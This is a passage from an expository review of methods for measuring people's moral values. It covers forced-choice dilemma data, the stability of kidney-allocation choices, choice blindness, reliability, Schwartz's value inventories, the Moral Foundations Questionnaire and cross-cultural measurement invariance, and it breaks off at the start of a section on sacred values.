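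Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray that the first two options contain the word "kill" and the third does not, though it could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, their third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, which shows that the wording mattered. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

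The reply also reported unpublished data from the game. After their 13 decisions, players could adjust a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning that the factor should not count. Among 585,531 players, the midpoint was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status. It was not the most common position for age, and most players still favoured the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have pulled the results towards those of the forced choices. The two teams therefore agree that many people who save the woman or the executive in a forced choice would not want a car to follow that rule. They disagree about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment.

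Forced choices can hide some non-welfare commitments. Suppose a car will kill either a man or a woman who are alike in every other way. The loss of welfare is about the same in either case, so someone who insists that the car ignore the victims' sex seems to care about how the car chooses. Awad and colleagues note that the best she can do in a forced choice is disregard sex when she answers. The analysis would then give her a weight of zero on sex, as it would for a player who has no view on the matter, so the data can't distinguish a principle of equal treatment from indifference.

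Her reason may still be about welfare. She may think people would live in fear, or feel degraded, if cars on every street gave their lives less weight than their neighbours'. Or she may have chosen the answer that sounds most respectable. Bigman and Gray's results show that forced choices miss a widely endorsed principle, but they don't show why people endorse it.

Additive weights also misrepresent anyone with an absolute rule. A player who would never sacrifice a human for any number of dogs can be assigned a very large weight on species, but as long as the weight is finite, enough dogs will outweigh one human. Because an additive model requires an exchange rate between all the things it weighs, it can't be used to test whether such a rate always exists.

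### Asking about the same patients again

Researchers usually ask each question once. If people's answers change from day to day, a model built on those answers, or even a system for allocating kidneys, may rest on passing opinions. To find out how common such changes are, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, shuffling the order of the features and swapping the patients between left and right so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

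Their first study described patients by four features: decades of life gained, child dependents, alcohol consumption before diagnosis and past serious crimes. The second used five: years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The analysis excluded people who completed less than half of the task, which left only 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

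The measure is response stability, for which a later paper by the same group gives this formula:

response stability = times the person chose their own most frequent answer / times they saw the pair

The lowest possible stability score is 50%, but even someone who answers at random will usually score higher, because one answer will usually come up more often by chance. If a person sees a pair six times and tosses a fair coin each time, their expected score is about 66%. Researchers should therefore compare scores with the score expected from random answers, not with zero.

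In the easy pairs, nearly all participants chose the same patient and rarely changed their answers. For example, one patient would gain 20 years, had two dependents and had waited five years, while the other would gain five years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose the first patient 99.2% of the time, and response stability was 99%. A harder pair set a gain of 25 years and two dependents against a gain of 20 years, one dependent and a longer wait. Participants split 63 to 37, and stability was 85.8%. The paper's abstract says that people changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10–18% of the time, though its results for the individual pairs show about 10–14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six repeated pairs.

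Carelessness does not seem to explain why people sometimes went against their usual choice. They took longer over those answers, for example 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 in one of the controversial pairs. They could also go back and correct a slip before confirming, and did so in fewer than 2% of trials. The better predictor was the gap between the two patients under the person's own weights. In the controversial pairs, the bigger the gap, the more stable the answer (r = 0.43), as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for someone whose values stay the same.

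The number of features that differed mattered less. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as did the three controversial pairs, yet people answered it with almost perfect consistency. People can handle five differences as long as the important ones favor the same option.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Patients now had eight features, including the chance that their body would reject the kidney. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and 132 completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session.

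On average, participants departed from their most frequent answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were again less stable on pairs that were difficult by their own weights. Answers were also less stable among people who considered more features, and modestly less stable among people who took longer to answer. The low completion rate is a weakness because people who stay for five sessions may be more conscientious than those who leave after one. If so, these figures would overstate how stable the general population's answers are.

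People also give unstable answers in tasks without long lists of features. In *How stable are moral judgments?* (2023), Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave people the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8–20% of participants in that study switched between saying that someone should make the sacrifice and saying that they should not. The kidney percentages are similar, but they measure the share of answers that differ from a person's usual one, not the share of people who switched, so the similarity doesn't mean that the two tasks are equally unstable.

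### Whether the weights themselves change

A person's answers might change between sessions because her priorities are changing, or because she occasionally contradicts priorities that stay the same. To test which was happening, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and used it to predict her choices for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of two different people.

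Some of this disagreement comes from the method. Sixty choices are not many for fitting a model, so two sessions would give somewhat different models even if the person followed one fixed rule. The researchers checked this by simulating people who applied a strict rule without error. Models of these simulated people agreed with each other on about 88% of pairs. The researchers take the gap between this figure and the 80% for real people as evidence that real people change how they decide. But real people also waver on close calls, which the simulation left out, so steady weights with some random error could produce at least part of the gap.

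Random error does not easily explain a decline in agreement over time, because it should make two sessions disagree just as much whether they are two or eight days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12. There is probably some drift, but for most people it is small over a week or two.

They also split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their models were. Most people were stable in both respects (147) or unstable in both (153). Those stable in both started with fairly simple models and relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Those unstable in both kept using many features and kept changing how much each one counted. Another 49 people had stable answers but unstable models, and they also simplified over time. The remaining 55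 had unstable answers but similar models in each session, as one would expect of people with steady priorities who find many cases close. A median split labels half of the participants "unstable" however stable they all are, so these numbers do not show how common instability is.

One common method for predicting a person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, predictions usually got worse as time passed after the model was trained. All of these predictions were about further hypothetical patients, and the participants were not doctors or people waiting for a kidney. Neither kidney study tested whether the weights predict behavior outside the survey.

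### How people decide between two patients

A set of weights can predict a person's choices without describing how she makes them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about whom they would give a kidney to and why. Two of the three pairs they discussed came from the earlier study, in which many people had changed their answers.

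Many participants said they did something close to adding up weighted features, but they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. Half used thresholds or otherwise weighed features nonlinearly. One participant considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others ignored small differences in waiting time. Several ranked the features and looked at the second only if the patients were close on the first, while others gave each patient points. Some cared about dependents only if the children were young, so the weight they gave one feature depended on another.

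These rules can produce choices that no set of weights could reproduce. Suppose someone chooses the patient who would gain more years of life, but treats differences of less than five years as a tie and then chooses the patient with more dependents. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 13 and has one, and C would gain 16 and has none. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in both cases the difference is only three years. But C would gain six years more than A, so she prefers C to A, and her choices form a circle. The Bradley-Terry model gives each patient a single score, and scores cannot form a circle. It would therefore have to treat one of her choices as a mistake, even though she followed her rule every time.

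The interviews also help show whether a weight reflects a concern for welfare, since people can give a factor the same weight for different reasons. Suppose a study finds that people give lower priority to heavy drinkers. Some participants thought drinkers would take worse care of the new kidney, which is a reason about welfare. Others thought that a patient who had ignored warnings was responsible for the illness and had a weaker claim, which is a reason about desert. Waiting time was just as ambiguous. Some participants took it as a sign of urgency or years of suffering on dialysis, while others thought it was fair to favor those who had been in the queue longest.

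A pairwise choice task could separate these reasons by adding the missing facts, such as that both patients will take equally good care of the kidney. The kidney surveys partly do this, since they list years of life gained and, in the larger study, the chance of rejection. If respondents still count past crimes when these are equal, a concern for desert is a reasonable explanation. But they may assume that a violent man is likely to hurt somebody else, in which case total welfare would differ.

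Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then noticed while comparing two patients that being able to work might be a sign of a better life after the transplant. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and some said that more information might change their answers. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common such changes are, and an interviewer who keeps asking for reasons may cause some of them. Still, the interviews show that people can change an answer because they have thought of something new.

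### Order effects and choice blindness

Answers also change with the order of the cases, even though the order gives no reason to judge a case differently. People who have just condemned pushing the man off the footbridge are more likely to condemn pulling the lever as well. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, and making people pause and consider other versions of the case did not reduce it.

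This is a problem for the view that people's answers just report principles they already hold, because at least some of the philosophers seem to have chosen a principle to fit the judgements they had just made. It also complicates the kidney results, since the researchers shuffled the features each time and some answers may have changed because of the order rather than the passage of time.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate on a paper form how much they agreed with moral statements, such as ones about whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime. When participants turned the page back, two of the statements had been reversed but the ratings were unchanged, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.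 The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view, and many gave coherent arguments for it. Psychologists call this failure to notice the change "choice blindness".

This result shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a settled value, since people can produce one for a position they rejected a few minutes earlier. This applies to the kidney interviews too, which rely on people's stated reasons. The participants may still have had moral views. Some may have misread the statement the second time, or felt awkward about contradicting a form in their own handwriting, and about three in ten noticed both changes.

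### What a changed answer means

Suppose someone chooses between the same two patients, A and B, ten times and answers A, A, B, A, B, A, A, A, B, A. Someone else answers A seven times in a row and then B three times. Both have a response stability of 70%, but it would be odd to treat them the same way.

The first pattern looks like **noise**. The person has a lasting preference for A but occasionally chooses B because she is tired or distracted, or because the choice is close. If so, researchers can find her preference by repeating the question and taking her most common answer. The second pattern could be **reflection**. If he has thought of a reason for choosing B, his most common answer is out of date, and researchers should use his latest one.

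The person may also have **no settled value**. She has no view about these two patients until someone asks, and then makes one up from whatever is prominent at that moment. Asking more questions will not help in this case, because an average of her answers mostly reflects the conditions under which the researchers asked. Her answers will vary in the same way if she has considered the patients and finds them equally deserving, but that indifference is a settled view.

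Repeated choices alone can't always separate these explanations. Keswani and colleagues make this point about the people who relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they care about most, or they may have been tired of the survey. Several kinds of further data would help:

- The sequence of answers. Noise should produce switches back and forth, while reflection should produce a change that lasts.
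- Random changes to things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of cases. If these shift someone's answers in a predictable direction, she probably has no settled view about the case.
- New arguments or facts, given to a random half of the participants. If only this half changes, and the change is still there a month later, reflection is the likely cause.
- A chance to see both answers and say which one to keep. Because of choice blindness, researchers should also slip in an answer that the person never gave. If she defends the false answer as readily as her real ones, her endorsement means little.

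For most participants, the results of the kidney studies are most consistent with noise. Their answers are nearly perfectly stable in easy cases and less stable in close ones, and the models of their choices change only a little over time. But participants with no settled view about close cases would produce much the same results, and neither study asked people to choose between their own conflicting answers.

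### What unreliable answers do to correlations

Unstable answers also make it harder to see whether values predict behaviour. Charles Spearman, a pioneer of psychological measurement, worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences between them. Researchers often estimate it by testing people twice and correlating the scores. In the CNI model of dilemma judgements, sensitivity to norms had a retest correlation of 0.84 over a month, and the general preference for inaction had one of 0.41. Suppose each has a true correlation of 0.50 with some behaviour, and the measure of that behaviour has a reliability of 0.60. The observed correlation will be 0.50 × √(0.84 × 0.60) = 0.35 for sensitivity to norms,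 but only 0.50 × √(0.41 × 0.60) = 0.25 for the preference for inaction. A researcher might wrongly conclude that sensitivity to norms matters more for this behaviour.

Response stability can't go into this formula because it is not the same as reliability. In one controversial kidney pair, participants split 53 to 47 and had an average stability of 86.4%. If every participant had been exactly that stable, the variance of each person's own answers would be 0.864 × 0.136 = 0.118, out of a total variance of 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.249. That leaves a reliability of about 0.53 for a single answer. The real figure would be somewhat higher, since people differed in how stable they were. In the easy pairs, stability was 99%, but reliability must be close to zero because people's answers hardly differed. When everyone gives the same answer every time, it may be a good guide to what people value, but it can't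 predict which of them will act on it.

Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated and that every change in answers between tests is an error. If some people really changed their minds between tests, the retest correlation understates how well the survey measured their views on the day, and the corrected figure will be too high.

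## Value inventories: rating and ranking general principles

Researchers use value inventories to ask people directly about general principles, rather than inferring what they value from their answers about particular cases, as in sacrificial dilemmas and kidney choices. Respondents rate or rank items such as "equality", or say how much they resemble somebody who cares about equality. An inventory takes a few minutes to complete, so large international surveys can include one.

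### From Rokeach's rankings to Schwartz's portraits

Modern inventories descend mainly from the work of the American psychologist Milton Rokeach. In 1973 he proposed that people all hold the same 36 values and differ only in how they rank them. As Steinert explains, 18 are "terminal" values, or desirable end states, such as self-respect. The other 18 are "instrumental" values, or ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage. Respondents to Rokeach's survey ranked each list of 18 by importance.

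Ranking prevents respondents from saying that every value is extremely important. But it doesn't allow ties, and because the ranks from 1 to 18 always add up to 171, a respondent can't move courage up without moving another value down. The ranks also don't show whether her top value matters slightly more to her than her second or ten times as much.

Shalom Schwartz kept Rokeach's idea of a universal list but relied mainly on ratings. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. Each value has a short explanation, such as "PLEASURE (gratification of desires)". The scale runs from 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance), with −1 for anything opposed to their values. Before rating the list, respondents pick their most and least important values from it, which gives them two fixed points for rating the others.

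In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), people read a sentence or two about someone, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and say how much that person is like them. Researchers infer respondents' values from these answers, so nobody has to rate a value by name. Respondents need only recognise their values in another person, whereas the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) works only if they have abstract values in mind and can report them.

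Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, compared the SVS with three versions of the PVQ:

| Instrument | Items | Average alpha, ten values | Samples in which all ten values were distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | 0.61 | 30% of 49 |
| PVQ21 | 21 | 0.57 | 79% of 71 |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 0.64 | 44% of 97 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 0.77 | 80% of 90 |

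Alpha measures internal consistency, or how well the items meant to measure one value go together. If a scale has k items with an average correlation of r, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Psychologists usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. Most values in the PVQ21 have only two items, and two items that correlate at 0.40 give an alpha of 0.80/1.40 = 0.57. Six such items would give 2.40/3.00 = 0.80. Low alphas on the PVQ21 therefore partly reflect short scales. Alphas also rise when researchers combine values, because the combined scales have more items. In *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a Polish study from 2025, alphas for four broad groups of values ranged from 0.81 to 0.90.

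The last column makes the PVQ21 look better than it should, because values are harder to tell apart in small samples and in poor countries. All the PVQ21 samples came from the European Social Survey and had more than 1,000 respondents from relatively developed countries. Most samples for the other instruments had 150 to 300 people and came from both richer and poorer countries.

Alpha doesn't measure whether people would give the same ratings next year. Steinert's review suggests that ratings are fairly stable but can change. Benevolence became more important to people after an exercise in which they persuaded themselves of its importance, and the change lasted up to a month. Emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. But Schwartz and colleagues found no significant change in values in Central and Eastern Europe five or six years after communism collapsed.

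### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz's list has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence concerns people one knows well, while universalism concerns all people and nature. Schwartz derived the list from three requirements of human life that he considered universal: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups.

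Schwartz arranged the values in a circle according to whether people can pursue them together. Power and achievement are neighbours, since success often brings status. Both lie opposite universalism and benevolence, because people seeking their own advancement often neglect the interests of others. A second axis sets self-direction and stimulation against security, conformity and tradition. If the theory is right, a person's attitudes should become steadily less related to her values as one moves round the circle from the most relevant value to the least. *Basic Human Values* illustrates this with more than 35,000 Europeans' views on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was lower among people who put more weight on tradition and conformity, and higher among those who put more weight on universalism and hedonism.

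Researchers test the circle of ten values with multidimensional scaling. They correlate people's ratings of every pair of items, then place the items on a flat map so that items with higher correlations are closer together. If the theory holds, the items for each value occupy their own wedge, and the wedges come in the predicted order. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries added local values they thought were missing from the survey, but these fitted into the existing ten.

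Confirmatory factor analysis, a stricter method, gives less tidy results. Researchers specify in advance which items belong to which value, then test whether the correlations match. Knoppen (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, notes that early tests separated the ten values poorly. This is less of a problem for Schwartz's theory because he regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide wherever it is useful. He later divided it into 19 narrower values, splitting universalism, for example, into tolerance, concern for all people and care for nature. The PVQ-RR measures all 19, and they were distinct in 65% of samples. If the boundaries are a matter of convenience, researchers shouldn't treat "people have ten basic values" as a discovery about how many things people care about.

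### Centring a person's ratings

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. To correct for this, researchers often subtract each person's average rating from all of her ratings, which they call centring. The ratings in this example are invented, and use a scale from 1 to 6:

| Value | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Ana, centred | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5 | 4 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
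| Benevolence | 6 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Tradition | 6 | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Power | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's raw rating for universalism is higher than Ben's. After centring, universalism is Ben's highest value and one of Ana's two lowest. If protecting strangers conflicted with a local tradition, we would expect from the centred scores that Ben would side with the strangers and Ana with the tradition. Schwartz recommends centring because he thinks the relative importance of competing values is what influences behaviour.

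Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that researchers should not routinely centre value ratings. Ana may habitually tick high numbers, but she may also care more than Ben about all four values, and centring erases that difference. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, people with higher average ratings were more likely to feel that their lives had a direction (r = 0.22). Borg and Bardi suggest that the average partly measures how much values guide a person's life. A general tendency to give favourable answers could produce some of this correlation, because respondents also rated their own sense of direction.

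Centring can change a study's conclusions as well as the size of its correlations. In the same data, universalism correlated at 0.16 with a sense of direction before centring and −0.02 afterwards. The correlation between tradition and good health went from −0.10 to −0.22, while that between tradition and attending religious services hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.26. Part of the shift is arithmetic, because each person's centred scores must add up to zero. If the centred scores for ten values vary equally between people, their correlations with one another must average −1/9, even if everyone who cares more about one value also cares more about the rest.

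Raw and centred scores are both useful for finding out what people are committed to. A forest owner who cares deeply about her forest, and just as deeply about everything else, would get a centred score of zero for nature, which doesn't mean she is indifferent to it.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Schwartz's lists include non-moral values as well as moral ones. In *Measuring Morality in Videogames Research*, Ryan, Formosa and colleagues class the SVS and PVQ as measures of what people find important rather than of moral judgement. They class the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) the same way, which seems only partly right because half of its original version consists of moral claims that people accept or reject.

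The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. They argued that cultures build their moralities on a small number of shared intuitions, and that psychologists had concentrated too much on harm and fairness. The first version (MFQ-1) has 30 items on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first half, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements like "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

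The relevance half fits poorly with the theory. If moral judgements are mostly fast intuitions, as the theory holds, people may not know which considerations produced their judgements, and their ratings may show only which considerations they think should matter.

The questionnaire's reliability is uneven. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, gave it to 840 people in the United States and India and found alphas of 0.66 for care, 0.64 for fairness, 0.79 for loyalty, 0.78 for authority and 0.86 for purity. With six items per foundation, an alpha of 0.64 implies an average correlation of only about 0.23 between the fairness items. The five-factor structure fitted better than simpler ones in the original analyses, but several later studies found its fit well below the usual standard.

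One reason fairness items might not correlate with each other is that people disagree about what is fair. Some may think everyone in a firm should get the same bonus, while others may think those who did more should get more. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). They treat these as separate dimensions, so a person can score high on both.

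To build the revised questionnaire (MFQ-2), Atari and colleagues wrote 116 items and discarded the weaker ones in successive surveys of 840, 971 and 1,549 people that together covered the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave 50 candidate items to 3,902 people in 19 populations, aiming for a final set of 36, or six per foundation. One candidate for loyalty was "It is more important to be a good team member than to express oneself". People rate how well each item describes them, from "does not describe me at all" to "extremely well". Unlike the MFQ-1, the MFQ-2 has no relevance questions. Atari and colleagues report that it was reliable across the 19 populations and that, in a further 1,410 people, it predicted other measures better than the MFQ-1 did.

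Researchers often use these scores to describe political differences. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people on the left prioritize care and especially equality. Conservatives consider all six foundations important and rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than the left does. Both sides value proportionality, which a single fairness scale could not have shown.

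### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, Matthew Jones Chesters and Caspar Van Lissa published a rival questionnaire in 2019, in *Mapping morality with a compass*. In their theory, moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation, and each type of problem produces its own type of rule. They list seven types of rule: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. They leave out purity because it does not correspond to any of these problems.

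The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire has the same two halves as the MFQ-1, with three items per domain in each half, or 42 in all. In one item, agreeing that a starving person may steal food lowers the respondent's score for respecting property. Curry and colleagues report that the seven-factor structure held up over four studies, while the MFQ-1's five factors did not. They published before the MFQ-2 existed, so their comparison does not show which current questionnaire is better.

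Cooperation makes people better off, but a rule can exist because it benefited our ancestors even if nobody follows it for that reason. The theory therefore doesn't imply that all morality is about welfare. Ratings of the starving thief item can also mislead. Someone who treats property as an absolute rule in every other situation may still agree that the hungry may steal. Someone else may disagree only because she thinks tolerating theft would leave more people hungry.

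### Comparing countries

Suppose people in one country rate purity higher than people in another. They may care more about purity, or they may understand the items differently or use the scale differently. Researchers can compare countries only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in both. A simple model of a rating shows what this requires:

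rating = a + b × v

Here v is how much the person cares about the value, b is how strongly the item responds to it, and a is the rating the item would get if v were zero. There are three levels of invariance:

- Configural: the same items go together in both countries. If the items about loyalty and authority form two groups in one country and a single group in the other, there is no common scale to compare.
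- Metric: b is also the same, so caring one unit more raises the rating equally in both places. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether religious people care more about purity in both countries.
- Scalar: a is the same as well. Only then can they compare averages.

To see why the last level matters, suppose v is 3 and b is 0.8 in both countries, but a is 1.0 in the first and 1.6 in the second, perhaps because the translated item sounds milder. The average ratings will be 3.4 and 4.0, and a careless researcher will report a difference in values that doesn't exist.

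The PVQ21 has often failed tests of scalar invariance. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) summarises tests with data from the European Social Survey. Researchers had to merge neighbouring values until only seven were left, and these seven had metric but not scalar invariance. So the many published comparisons of average value scores between European countries may not be meaningful.

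More recently, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found that it consistently measured all 19 values and the four broader groups. This supports using it within China but doesn't establish that Chinese and German averages are comparable. A 2026 review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, found that the PVQ had the best internal consistency among instruments for Schwartz's values, but a questionnaire can be internally consistent in every country while measuring something slightly different in each.

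The MFQ-1 has done worse on tests of invariance. Atari and colleagues cite Iurino and Saucier's test of the 20-item version in 27 countries, which did not find the invariance needed for comparisons. The MFQ-1 failed at all three levels of invariance between Iran and the United States, and one item, about acts being "unnatural", was hard to translate. Doğruyol and colleagues found the five factors stable across Western and non-Western societies, but they sorted all countries into just two groups, which can hide differences within each. Invariance can also fail within a country. In 2016, Davis and colleagues found metric but not scalar invariance between Black and White Americans.

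For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues used a more lenient method called alignment. It finds the set of group averages that leaves as few large differences between items as possible, without requiring every a and b to be equal. This is sensible with 19 populations, since exact equality would be very unlikely, but passing is weaker evidence than full scalar invariance. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), Atari and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were all educated enough to complete a survey online. A later analysis of answers from more than 1,000 trainee teachers in Ghana found only weak support for the theory's division of the foundations into those that protect individuals and those that bind groups together.

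Invariance can also fail over time or between languages. In an abstract for Penn State's Moral Measures Workshop in March 2026, Raluca Szekely-Copindean argues that recruiting more diverse samples isn't enough and that researchers have to test comparability each time. The abstract's examples are the PVQ over repeated surveys and translations of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

### What a high rating leaves open

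Even a perfectly comparable score would not show why somebody holds a value. Some of Schwartz's scales are about welfare by definition. He describes benevolence as preserving and enhancing the welfare of people one is close to, and universalism as protecting the welfare of all people and of nature. Other scales look more promising as measures of non-welfare commitments, but somebody could score high on any of them for reasons based on welfare.

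Purity comes closest to measuring a non-welfare commitment, because the item about disgusting acts stipulates that no one is harmed. Respondents may not believe that, though, and it is disputed whether people who condemn such acts implicitly see a victim. Beliefs about the soul also make it harder to tell whether a rule concerns welfare. Atari and colleagues mention Brahmins in India who think it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. The rule seems to an outsider to benefit no one, but it concerns the father's welfare if a believer thinks his soul will suffer when the son breaks it.

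Atari and colleagues include a welfare reason in their definition of **authority**, which is deference to legitimate authorities and traditions, "seen as providing stability and fending off chaos". Someone who gives authority the highest rating because riots get people killed will get the same score as someone who does so because they think children owe their parents obedience regardless of the consequences.

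**Loyalty** usually benefits the group, and people who rate it highly may simply care more about their own group's welfare than about outsiders'. Such partiality is still a concern for welfare. A better sign of a non-welfare commitment would be loyalty to a group that no longer exists, or to a friend who would never learn of a betrayal and would lose nothing by it. The general items don't distinguish this kind of loyalty from partiality.

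Support for proportionality might reflect a belief about what people deserve or a belief about incentives. A manager can think nobody deserves anything and still reward the best workers to get everyone to work harder.

The PVQ-RR measures **care for nature** with items such as "It is important to her to care for nature". *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes this item and found the scale to be the most internally consistent of the 19, with an alpha of 0.87. But a high alpha doesn't show why respondents value nature, since someone thinking only of their village's drinking water could answer just as consistently. *When cultures clash*, a study of attitudes to migrants, left this value out because it was neither clearly personal nor clearly social.

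A researcher who counts high scores for purity or nature as non-welfare commitments is assuming what the questionnaire was supposed to find out. These examples do not show that people's reasons are always about welfare, and follow-up questions could separate the possibilities. For instance, they could ask whether respondents would still want the forest protected if a treatment plant supplied the water and nobody ever visited.

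### No rate of exchange

The main limit of inventories is that they don't show how much of one value a person would give up for another. Suppose two sisters each inherit 40 hectares of forest, and both rate caring for nature a 6 and caring for their family a 5. A timber company offers each sister enough for her forest to pay for treatment that would give a sick cousin two more years of good health. The first sister thinks a year of the cousin's health is worth 30 hectares, so two years are worth 60 and she sells. The second thinks a year is worth 10 hectares, so two years are worth 20 and she keeps the forest. Both decisions are consistent with the ratings they gave.

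Ratings can't settle this because the sisters rated nature in general, not a definite amount of it such as 40 hectares. Rating nature above family cannot mean that any amount of nature outweighs any benefit to a relative, because then the first sister could not sell even one tree to help her family. Weights from a pairwise choice task do give exchange rates, because respondents choose between definite amounts. Ratings also don't distinguish, at the top of the scale, someone who would want a very high price for her forest from someone who would refuse every price.

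The numbers also probably don't measure importance in equal steps. In another abstract for the Penn State workshop, Vladimir Chituc reports that on rating scales for moral wrongness and 26 other things, each step corresponds to a constant ratio rather than a constant amount. If each step meant a doubling, for example, a 6 would mean twice as much as a 5 and 32 times as much as a 1. Averaging such ratings would understate how strongly some people feel. Chituc recommends magnitude estimation, in which people give numbers in proportion to how wrong something seems, and reports that it better predicted the length of 25,000 federal prison sentences. Magnitude estimation would improve the ratings, but the sisters would still need to say how many hectares they had in mind.

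Two people with the same profile may also interpret its values differently. Steinert describes the psychologist Gregory Maio's view that abstract values are best understood through concrete examples, since people who endorse loyalty may disagree about which acts are loyal. One sister may think that caring for nature forbids felling any trees, while the other thinks it requires thinning them every ten years.

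Defenders of inventories can reply that critics misunderstand what inventories are for. Schwartz deliberately leaves context out of his instruments because he wants to measure priorities that hold across situations, though he accepts that someone's priorities at work or in the family may vary around these. The European Social Survey (2023) justifies its values questions similarly, arguing that separate questions about religion, politics and work give piecemeal results that a measure of broad motivations can connect. Schwartz (2022) also agrees that people trade off competing values when they act, and that only values relevant to the situation affect what they do.

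This is a good reply for describing how groups differ on average or how a population changes over decades. Over many decisions of different sizes, someone who cares more about nature than about wealth will probably favour nature more often than someone with the opposite order, although how closely ratings match behaviour has to be tested. But a trade-off in Schwartz's sense depends on which values rank higher, whereas the sisters' decision depends on amounts. Anyone deciding for them whether to sell the forest would have to ask them about the forest, the money and the cousin.

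## Sacred values: refusing to trade one value for another

Researchers have to ask about a trade directly to distinguish a forest owner who would want a very high price from one who would refuse any price. On the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, for example, respondents state how much money they would need to be paid to kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. Their answers can differ from what ratings show. In *Omission and Compromise*, Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020) describe a study of the 2013 Italian election in which the political centre scored unexpectedly high on this scale but not on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

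A sacred value is one its holder says may not be traded for any amount of another good. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values come from moral rules about actions. On this view, an owner who refuses to sell trees at any price objects to taking part in the sale as well as to losing the trees.

### The marks of a sacred value

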